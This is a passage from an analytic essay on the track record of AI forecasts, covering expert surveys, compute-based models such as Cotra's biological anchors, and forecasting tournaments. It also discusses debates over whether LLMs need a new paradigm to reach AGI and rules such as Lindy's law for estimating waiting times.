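Alexander's explanation is that people give a number of years that sounds right instead of working out a date. A task that seems fairly hard is "five to ten years away" in both 2016 and 2022. Between the two surveys, the median forecast for a milestone moved three years later, halfway between what we would see if experts named a fixed date (no change) and if they named a fixed number of years away (six years later). This would explain why experts were much more accurate in the 2016 survey than in the next, since a guess of about seven years happened to be correct in 2016. If so, the 2016 survey's success is weaker evidence of expert foresight than it first seems.

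### Go, radiology and driverless cars

In May 2014 the magazine *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, when a machine would beat a top professional without a head start. He said maybe ten years, but that he did not like making predictions. His program, Crazy Stone, had just beaten a professional who gave it a four-stone head start. Nick Bostrom reached the same figure that year in his book *Superintelligence* by projecting the recent improvement of Go programs, about one rank a year. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, 22 months after the *Wired* article.

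Coulom was a specialist who had helped invent Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program explores possible continuations of a game and concentrates on those that have gone well so far. AlphaGo used this method but added deep neural networks to suggest promising moves and evaluate positions. Projecting the old rate of progress was misleading because that rate came from programs without such networks. This is the kind of error Byrnes has in mind, and Coulom made it despite his expertise and the warning he had attached to his guess.

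Geoffrey Hinton, who helped start the deep-learning boom with AlexNet, made the opposite error in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

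Hinton has a point about reading images, but he drew a conclusion about a whole occupation from a forecast about one task. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software that helped to sort and read mammograms cut radiologists' readings by 44%, and the screening found more cancers. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, talk to patients and other doctors, and take legal responsibility for the result. Each product usually covers only a few conditions, so a hospital needs many of them to cover what one radiologist does.

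The makers of driverless cars were wrong more often and with less excuse. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years, but Waymo's limited service in Phoenix took eight years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021, but in 2022 it gave up on Argo AI, the company building the system. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not begin carrying passengers until 2025, in a small number of cars with an employee on board.

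All of these people had something to sell, but the technical problem also misled neutral observers. A car that handles 99% of situations is impressive in a demonstration but too unreliable to use as a taxi. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal crash about once every 80 million miles, so developers have to eliminate mistakes that hardly ever occur in testing. AI can reach average human performance long before it becomes reliable enough to work alone. Forecasters who define AGI by its ability to replace workers have to allow time for it to become that reliable, and tests of a system's best performance give little idea of how long that will take.

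### Forecasts from computing power

Some forecasters made predictions without guessing which AI method would work. They estimated how much computing a brain does, worked out when machines would match it at a reasonable price, and assumed that researchers would find a way to use the hardware. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this approach to predict that a supercomputer would match the brain by 2010. The largest computers passed his estimate of the brain's speed, about 10 trillion operations a second, in the early 2000s, but nothing like human intelligence followed for many years. This does not refute Moravec, who had allowed several more decades for intelligent robots, but it shows that the hardware date is at best the earliest date at which AGI becomes practical.

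Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has the most impressive record in this group. From around 2000 he expected AGI in about 2025 to 2028, because he thought that exponential growth in computing power and data would make general learning methods more and more valuable. On his blog at the end of 2011 he gave a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which leaves a long tail of late dates. If the wait starts at the end of 2011, the mode is 13 years and the mean is 16. From

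mode = e^(μ − σ²) and mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

it follows that σ is about 0.37. The median then falls around the end of 2026, and the central 90% of the distribution runs from about 2020 to 2039. The curve leaves roughly a 26% chance for the 2030s. In 2023 Legg still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

One part of his 2011 forecast can be scored. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system with basic vision, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato fits the description closely. As Alexander recounts, it used one network to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It appeared in May 2022, about two and a half years late, which is very good for a forecast made before AlexNet.

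Legg's record is evidence against part of Byrnes's argument, though Legg's main forecast is still open. Byrnes assumes that the next decades of AI research will be no more predictable than the last ones, but Legg seems to have predicted the last ones tolerably well without knowing that transformers would exist. Computing power kept growing through every change of method, so a forecast that relied on this growth did not fail when the method changed. Legg's success may still be a selection effect, because many people made long-range forecasts around 2000 and the ones that look good are still quoted. Good forecasts from a small group with a shared reason are better evidence than one lucky guess, but Legg took the idea from the writer Ray Kurzweil, so their forecasts are not independent.

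Byrnes's conclusion holds even if Legg was right, because Byrnes objects to people who are nearly certain that AGI is decades away, and those people would then be wrong. Legg's success would mainly count against someone who used Byrnes's argument to claim that nothing can be said about dates.

### Biological anchors and the parameter that failed

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, built the most detailed model of this type in 2020. Her "biological anchors" model used biology to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. The lowest estimate, about 10²⁴ operations, was the computing that a brain does while a person grows up. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was all the computing done by nervous systems during evolution. Several estimates in between were for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She then estimated when somebody would be able and willing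 to pay for that much compute. Her forecast, weighted across these estimates, had a median of 2052.

A simplified version of the calculation shows what drives the date. Let R be the compute that training requires with the methods of 2020 and C the compute that a leading developer could afford in that year. The compute a developer can afford doubles a times a year, as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Better algorithms halve the requirement b times a year. The two quantities meet after

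T = log₂(R/C) / (a + b) years.

Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years, so b was about 0.4. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for the much harder task of building transformative AI. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the requirement for language models had been halving about every eight months, which makes b about 1.5. Over ten years, the requirement falls by a factor of 16 if it halves every two and a half years, and by a factor of about 33,000 if it halves every eight months.

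Suppose, in round numbers, that R is ten billion times C and affordable compute doubles 0.9 times a year. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress then gives a wait of about 26 years, until 2046, while the later estimate gives 14 years, until 2034. Her other main inputs have held up reasonably well, and by 2026 even people sympathetic to the model agreed that algorithmic progress was the input she got wrong.

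This failure matters because algorithmic progress is the part of the model that represents better methods. Cotra took a rate measured in image recognition, the most prominent area of AI just after 2012, and applied it to another kind of AI, where it was badly wrong. Her hardware and spending trends, which do not depend on method, were much more accurate.

Lack of data seems to explain Cotra's late date in 2020 better than a wish to sound respectable, though nobody can rule out the second explanation. Some critics suspect it because a median in the 2030s would have sounded wild in 2020, and a modeller with many uncertain inputs can settle on a respectable result without meaning to. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 and said that most of the change came from thinking and talking about the question more, not from events. Critics note that this shift went the same way as general opinion.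 But Hernandez and Brown's study was more or less the only attempt to measure algorithmic progress when she wrote, and using its figure without adjustment would still have given too late a date (about 2040 in the simplified version). The study also reported a much faster rate on a translation task, a 61-fold saving in three years, so a bolder modeller could have found a hint of faster progress.

Cotra's 2052 date for transformative AI could still be right. Her model assumes that enough compute will produce it, so if today's methods lack something essential, AGI could arrive later than she first estimated.

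### Tests of short forecasts since 2020

Several groups have since asked people for forecasts that could be checked within one to eight years, often with money or a public ranking at stake. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict scores on four benchmarks. They predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, would be 12.7% in June 2022. It was 50.3%. They overestimated progress on another benchmark, which measured whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them. They predicted 70.4%, and the best system got 66.6%.

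The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters' median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%, so knowledge of the subject evidently helped, but the experts still forecast poorly.

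Users of Metaculus did somewhat better on short-range questions. Alexander reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the site's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule gives an event that has happened s times in n trials a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). Metaculus beat the rule by 0.88 points on AI questions and by 1.25 points on all questions, so its users knew something about AI but less than about other subjects, though Metaculus may simply ask harder questions about AI. On the long-range question about weakly general AI, the site's forecast fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again for no very clear reason, and dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google published a larger language model that mostly confirmed an existing trend.

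The institute's standing panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP (2025) reports how 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered a round of questions in August and September 2025. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks, so they were a broader group than researchers who publish machine-learning papers.

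Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared these forecasts and others with events. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He took part in LEAP himself, so he had his own errors to report:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030; most others lower | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
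| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026; the average in every group was lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

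On LiveCodeBench Pro, AI passed the forecast for the end of 2026 a year early, only a few months after forecasters made it. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as rising in a straight line. Scores usually follow an S-curve, on which the natural measure of progress is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because the first adds about 0.7 to the log-odds and the second about 0.8. Going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.2. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and predicts 6% for the next year will therefore guess too low.

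Todd finds that only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive within six to eighteen. Events have moved at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers considered extreme, and AI revenue has exceeded the scenario's projections. But Todd covers only about eighteen months, during which progress stayed on the fast trend, so any forecast of fast progress would have looked good. His list also leans towards benchmarks and company revenue, where AI has done best. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

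The largest recent error concerned mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. When Todd wrote in October 2026, he could point to OpenAI's announcement on Navier–Stokes, which nobody had formally validated. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude a month later is much stronger evidence that the forecast was wrong. If it counts, AI solved such a problem in two years rather than the roughly thirty that the researchers expected. One could object that Alpöge steered the work, but Claude did enough of it that a date in the 2050s is clearly wrong.

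The LEAP experts did better on a broader question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or "substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The event they thought more likely than not has very probably happened, but their forecast left most of the probability for much later years or for no solution by 2040. Todd had given only a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

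### The pattern of the errors

Since about 2020, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks whose answers a computer can check, above all mathematics and programming. Forecasters have tended to expect too much, too soon, in robotics, driving and the replacement of whole occupations. The same respondents made both errors in the 2016 survey, so a general tendency to optimism or pessimism cannot explain them.

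The long forecasts probably make early arrivals look more common than they are. Suppose that in 2016 researchers expected two achievements in 2050, and that one arrives in 2025 and the other in 2080. In 2026 we can record an error of 25 years for the first, but we can't score the second yet. A fairer test uses only forecasts whose dates have passed. Alexander came close to this in 2023 when he scored the 2016 survey, and he counted equal numbers of early and late arrivals. But he judged the 2022 survey less than a year after it closed, when hardly any of the median dates had passed, so almost nothing could have counted as late. It is more telling that so many events in that survey fell outside the 90% range.

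Short forecasts miss by fewer years than long ones, but this is partly arithmetic. An event expected in three years can come at most three years early, while one expected in thirty can come up to thirty years early. Relative to the expected wait, short forecasts have hardly been better. Forecasters in 2021 were wrong by a factor of four about a score on the MATH benchmark less than a year away. In 2022, researchers predicted that some achievements were four to ten years away, and they came within three months. But many short forecasts about employment and GDP were correct because little changed. A shorter horizon helps when the quantity changes slowly, but in the areas of AI that developers have recently improved, a year has been long enough for large surprises.

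Researchers' forecasts of AGI itself have moved a long way. The dates below are those at which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance, from the four surveys that used the "every task" definition:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
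| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2022, when LLMs arrived, the forecast date for HLMI moved by one year. It then moved by 13 years between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences and journals than the earlier ones, but Grace and colleagues found that the added researchers held similar opinions, so the change in sample does not explain the jump. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Most of those tasks were already expected within ten years, which left less room to move. Even so, researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about AGI in general than about the particular things AI would have to learn. Portfolio points out that the most recent answers, from December 2024, were more than eighteen months old when they were published.

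A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Today's probability of AGI by 2040 should equal the expected value of next year's, because a forecaster who expects to be more confident next year should be more confident already. The HLMI date has moved earlier in all three revisions, by 1, 13 and 5 years. This is only weak evidence that forecasters react too slowly, since three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance alone. Sarma and colleagues think it significant that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved earlier together. That agreement would be stronger evidence if the sources were independent, but the people behind them read one another's work and watched the same product launches.

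Moving a current forecast several years earlier because of this record could count the same lesson twice. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the mistakes that made his forecasts too slow, and other forecasters have had the same chance to learn, so a forecast from late 2026 may already include the correction. Alexander also warned in 2023 against corrections of this kind, because people who think AGI is near and people who think it is far both find a bias in the forecasts that favours their own view.

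## Is another paradigm needed, and how soon might one appear?

Researchers now expect AGI sooner than they used to, but doubt that today's methods can reach it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field, and 76% of those who answered thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that more than 60% also expected human-like reasoning to need a large symbolic component, which would work with explicit rules and logic. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies, according to a summary by Teun van der Weij.

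The question was about scaling, but no leading company relies on scaling alone, as the training of reasoning models shows. A respondent could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect the first AGI to be a heavily modified LLM, so 76% is roughly an upper limit on the share who think AGI needs a new paradigm.

### The case that LLMs are not enough

Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks were the basis of AlexNet, thinks LLMs don't understand the physical world. The Vietnamese news site CafeF reports his arithmetic in *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI” tuyên bố*. Developers train a large LLM on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of about three bytes each. That is roughly 100 terabytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second,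 which adds up to about the same amount of data. LeCun concludes that a small child has already taken in as much data as the largest LLMs, including information about space, objects and cause and effect that people rarely write down.

The comparison of bytes is weaker than it looks, because children who are born blind miss nearly all of this visual data and still grow into intelligent adults. LeCun's point about the kind of data is stronger, though developers now train many LLMs on images and video as well as text.

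LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and what would happen after a given action. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build such models at his own company, AMI. In his preferred design, JEPA, one network converts the present scene into a list of numbers, and another predicts the list for a later scene. Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the real one. The system doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details like fluttering leaves. To choose an action, it predicts the results of several possible sequences of actions and picks the one that ends nearest the goal. Meta released one such model, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025. After training on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories that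 were new to it. This result is promising, but it is still far from a robot that can do a plumber's job.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that an LLM learns to imitate what people would say, has no goal in the world, and stops learning when its developers release it. In the Alberta Plan of 2022, he and two colleagues proposed an agent that learns from its own experience for as long as it runs, builds a model of its surroundings and uses that model to plan. Reasoning models partly meet his objection because they learn from whether their answers are correct, but they also stop learning when they are released.

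François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet thinks AI needs program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that explains the examples, with deep learning guiding the search. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints his 2024 claim that OpenAI set back AGI by five to ten years. He complained that OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing their research and that LLMs had drawn attention away from other ideas.

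Chollet's own test has since become evidence for the other side. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on the first version of ARC, which had gone unbeaten for five years, although at enormous cost. LLM-based systems passed 50% on the second version, released in March 2025, before the end of that year. Chollet reasonably replies that a reasoning model trying out chains of thought is already doing a kind of program search. If he is right, though, the companies he blames for the delay have been building part of what he wanted. In 2025 he also shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five.

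Symbolic methods can solve some of these puzzles without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program that searches for rules without learning from large datasets. It solved 13.33% of the public problems in the second version of ARC for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. Their result modestly supports the AAAI respondents who expect a mixture, since the two methods did better together than separately.

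These critics agree that LLMs are missing something, but LeCun would add a world model, Sutton lifelong learning, and Chollet program search. Some combination might be right, but otherwise most of them are wrong about the solution, even if they are all right about LLMs. This matters for timing because the next paradigm to appear may not be the one AGI needs.

### The case that LLMs are enough

For years, people have claimed that LLMs cannot do certain things, and LLMs have gone on to do many of them. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives his own errors as examples. In about 2021, he thought that predicting the next word could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He was also fairly sure that it would not give a model any internal picture of the world.

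Carlini compares the usual argument that LLMs have a limit to trying to reach the moon with taller towers and better balloons, which get closer but can never arrive. Physics explains why they can't, but nobody has found a comparable law for LLMs. The proposed limits are assumptions, and Carlini describes several that had already partly failed by early 2025. One was that a model can never do better than its training data, but language models trained on the games of weak chess players played better than any player in the data. He suggests that anyone who believes in a limit should name it now and agree to change their mind if LLMs pass it.

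Carlini does not conclude that LLMs will reach AGI. He still expects some obstacle but has no idea what it will be. LLMs might have a hard limit, as did support vector machines, which were popular in the 2000s before deep learning replaced them. Carlini was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, which gave him a reason to favour LLMs, but he concluded only that forecasters should have wide margins of error.

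The last barrier on Carlini's list was creating new knowledge, and LeCun had named nearly the same limit. *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, quotes him describing an LLM as a system with a giant memory that retrieves things but does not invent new solutions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with that. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains how Levent Alpöge and Claude divided the work. They started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, which used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. So an expert supplied an important idea, but Claude could not have retrieved the rest,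 because nobody had written it.

When Musk called the proof a sign of superintelligence, LeCun replied by pointing to AI's limits in the physical world, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He wrote that AI still can't drive a car anywhere a person could (level-5 driving), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and developers have billions of hours of recordings. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of experience of the world, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers.

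The first objection explains how people learn so quickly, but it also supports LeCun's argument. In 17 years of ordinary life, people seem to learn something about the world that LLMs do not get from their training data. His examples matter mainly for definitions of AGI that include manual work.

The proof doesn't resolve Sutton's objection either. An LLM with frozen parameters can keep what it works out during a long project only as text to reread. This may be enough for mathematics, where a model can write down each result and check it, but it is less obviously enough for a job that people get better at over several years without being able to explain how.

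### Hassabis's list

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two camps. According to a page on Manifold, he thinks AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs, but that large foundation models will be a key component of it. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists three abilities he says are still missing: learning after release, remembering and connecting information over long periods, and reasoning consistently instead of solving hard problems and then making basic mistakes. He has moved his date for AGI to 2028 or 2029, so he evidently expects these gaps to be closed soon.

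Researchers are working on the first two items. *The Post-Transformer Era* describes Titans, a Google design with a memory that changes while the model runs. The memory is a small neural network inside the larger one. When the model reads something that this network predicted badly, the network's parameters change a lot, and old information gradually fades. Titans therefore learns in a limited sense after training, although remembering a long document is much easier than getting better at a job.

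Genewein and colleagues would count such additions as an evolution of LLMs, while LeCun might call the same system proof that LLMs were not enough. A similar problem of definition arose in Manifold's market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, where the probability was 44% in February 2026. Under the market's rules, a model is a transformer if attention is the main way it moves information between parts of the input. An AGI could fail that test and still be an LLM trained mainly on text.

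Substantially modified LLMs seem more likely than not to reach AGI in the narrower, non-physical sense, because LLMs have so quickly overcome proposed limits on their abstract work. This judgement extrapolates from a trend, and Carlini's unknown obstacle could still appear. The case for a new paradigm is much stronger for physical work and learning on the job.

### A rule for the waiting time

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that AGI need not be far away even if it requires a new paradigm, because one could arrive soon. People who think a new paradigm is needed often conclude otherwise. He asks how far back in AI's development researchers would have to go to take a different path. LeCun would go back to the transformer but keep deep learning. Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Hardly anyone would abandon neural networks, since the brain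 is one.

Alexander estimates the waiting time from Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a number of years will probably last about as long again. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a more exact version in 1993. Suppose a paradigm is a years old and will lead for T years in total. If today is a random moment in its reign, the fraction already past, u = a/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within t years if T is no more than a + t, which means that u is at least a/(a + t). The chance of this is 1 − a/(a + t), so

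P(successor within t years) = t/(t + a)

The chance that a successor appears is 25% within a third of the current paradigm's age, 50% within its full age, and 75% within three times its age. Alexander dates LLMs from the transformer in 2017, which makes them nine years old, so the median wait for something equally important is nine years and the 25th percentile is three. For a change as large as deep learning, which he dates from 2010, the median is 16 years and the 25th percentile is about five. The chance of a successor within ten years is 10/19, or 53%, for LLMs and 10/26, or 38%, for deep learning.

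Counting from the end of 2026, the rule gives a 25% chance that the successor to LLMs appears before the 2030s and a 34% chance that it appears during them. For deep learning, the chances are 16% and 29%. These estimates are for the invention of a paradigm, not the arrival of AGI, and the invention could take years to develop. The rule also gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 27 years for LLMs and 48 years for deep learning. The average wait is infinite because the chance of a very long wait shrinks so slowly.

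The same formula follows from a different assumption that makes its weaknesses easier to see. Suppose new paradigms arrive at random, at an unknown but constant average rate, and the only evidence about the rate is that the last one arrived a years ago. With a standard prior that favours no particular time scale, the chance of another within t years is t/(t + a). The chance of at least k new paradigms in that time is (t/(t + a)) raised to the power k.

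Alexander considers only the next paradigm. If AGI needs two more advances as large as LLMs rather than one, the chance of getting all that is needed within ten years falls from 53% to 28%, and the median wait rises from nine years to about 22. The critics disagree so much about what is missing that it would be rash to assume the next successful idea will be the last one needed.

### The choice of reference class

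Alexander's reference class has a much larger effect on the answer than his exact dates:

| Advance the successor must match | Dated from | Age in 2026 | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 2 years | 2 years | 83% |
| LLMs, from their dominance | 2020 | 6 years | 6 years | 63% |
| LLMs, from the transformer | 2017 | 9 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning, from AlexNet | 2012 | 14 years | 14 years | 42% |
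| Deep learning, Alexander's date | 2010 | 16 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Backpropagation as a popular method | 1986 | 40 years | 40 years | 20% |

A forecaster can get almost any answer by deciding how big the next advance must be. The rule also works only if the forecast is made at a random time, but people tend to ask about the next paradigm when the current one is booming or seems to be in trouble. A paradigm's invention date is clear only in hindsight. Very few people in 2017 would have identified the transformer as the start of a new paradigm, and convolutional networks had existed for 23 years before AlexNet made them famous. The successor to LLMs may already be described in a paper that most researchers have ignored.

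Another approach is to look at how long earlier paradigms lasted. For MIT Technology Review, Hao (2019) and her colleagues did this in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*. They tracked the words in the abstract of every paper in the artificial intelligence section of a large public archive, up to 18 November 2018. Words such as "logic" and "rule" declined as researchers gave up writing knowledge into programs by hand, while "data" and "network" became more common. Neural networks then overtook other kinds of machine learning in the 2010s, and reinforcement learning rose quickly in the last few years of the count.

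Hao suggested that a different technique had dominated each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told her that the 2020s should be no different, so deep learning might soon lose its dominance.

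Seven years into the decade, deep learning is more dominant than ever. The evidence for the pattern was weaker than the number of papers suggested, because the archive's section began only in 1993 and did not cover the first three of the six periods. Hao acknowledged this, and that the archive held only a fraction of the field's work. She correctly identified the growth of reinforcement learning, which developers later used to build reasoning models. But she did not mention transformers or language models, although BERT had been released three months earlier.

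Her forecast's failure does not refute Alexander's rule. Counting from AlexNet, deep learning was about seven years old in January 2019, so the rule implied a 53% chance that it would lose its lead within the next eight years, which is close to even odds. The episode is better evidence against expecting paradigms to change every ten years. It also shows that AI can be transformed without the change people expect, since LLMs took over while deep learning remained the leading paradigm. By 2026, TechTarget reports, MIT Technology Review's editors were suggesting that what comes after LLMs might be more LLMs, which they called "LLMs+".

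### More researchers and harder ideas

If ideas get harder to find, the next paradigm should take longer than the last unless the number of researchers grows enough to compensate. The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, which found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doubling continued at about the same pace because the industry kept hiring. Alexander likewise says that growing numbers of researchers usually keep the time between advances roughly constant. He expects AI to advance faster than that because its workforce has grown unusually fast and AI systems will increasingly help, so he treats the rule's waiting times as an upper bound.

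Measuring effort instead of years in the rule could change the forecast a lot. If useful research effort doubles every five years, the next ten years will contain about four times as much effort as the past nine, and the chance of a successor to LLMs within ten years rises from 53% to 81%. If ideas also get harder to find at the same rate, the two effects cancel and the chance returns to 53%. If they get harder so fast that a year's useful progress halves every five years, the chance falls to 23%. Nobody has measured which case applies to new paradigms. Bloom and his colleagues studied steady improvement, where an industry can hire more people to improve a known approach, and their results may be a poor guide to how often somebody finds a new one.

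The field has grown. *The Pulse of AI Research* covers about 106,000 papers from the 15 months to March 2026, more than six times as many as Hao found in 25 years. The comparison exaggerates the growth because the newer count covers four sections of the archive instead of one. Many of the extra researchers also work on LLMs. Chollet's complaint about OpenAI is relevant here because, if LLMs have drawn people away from other ideas, research on alternatives could have grown slowly while the field boomed.

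Alexander himself points out that the leading companies have little reason to switch while LLMs keep improving. A trader on Manifold gave up a bet against the transformer for a similar reason, predicting that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and focus on reinforcement learning. Some company leaders still expect a major discovery. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI betting that there is another architecture to find, as big an improvement over the transformer as the transformer was over the networks it replaced. A company can believe this and still spend nearly all its computing budget on today's method.

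This is hard to reconcile with Alexander's claim that the rule gives an upper bound. If companies do not look seriously for a successor until LLMs stop improving, one could take longer to appear than the rule implies. Alexander answers that LLMs would be making progress towards AGI in the meantime, and that companies would quickly try existing proposals if progress stopped. But then the rule is wrong to assume a constant rate, because new paradigms would rarely take over during a boom and would do so much more often after it ended. Groups outside the leading companies, such as LeCun's, have raised enough money that a new paradigm could still emerge before the boom ends.

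The rule rebuts the argument that AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm, but it depends too much on the choice of reference class to support a forecast of 53% rather than, say, 35% or 70%.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used a similar rule to forecast AGI itself. He asked what probability someone should give AGI if they knew when research began, how much effort had gone into it and how often comparable projects succeed, but nothing about what AI could do. He called these probabilities "semi-informative priors".

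In the simplest version, each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 is a trial that could have produced AGI. Davidson's central assumption was that the first trial had a 1-in-300 chance of success, a figure he based partly on how often researchers achieve very ambitious scientific goals. Each failure then lowers the estimated chance a little. If the first trial's chance is 1/k and n trials have failed, the chance of success in the next m trials is

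m/(m + n + k − 1)

From 2020 to 2036, m is 16, n is 64 and k is 300, which gives a probability of about 4%. Davidson also tried counting trials by growth in research effort and in compute. Both were growing quickly, so a future year contained more trials than a past one, which raised the probability. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

Davidson's formula has the same form as Alexander's, with n + k − 1 in place of a. This value is 363 for Davidson and 9 for Alexander, so Davidson gets a 4% chance of AGI in 16 years, while Alexander gets a 53% chance of a new paradigm in ten. The two results do not conflict, because a new paradigm is a much more ordinary event than AGI. AI has changed paradigm several times, but researchers have tried for seventy years to build AGI without success.

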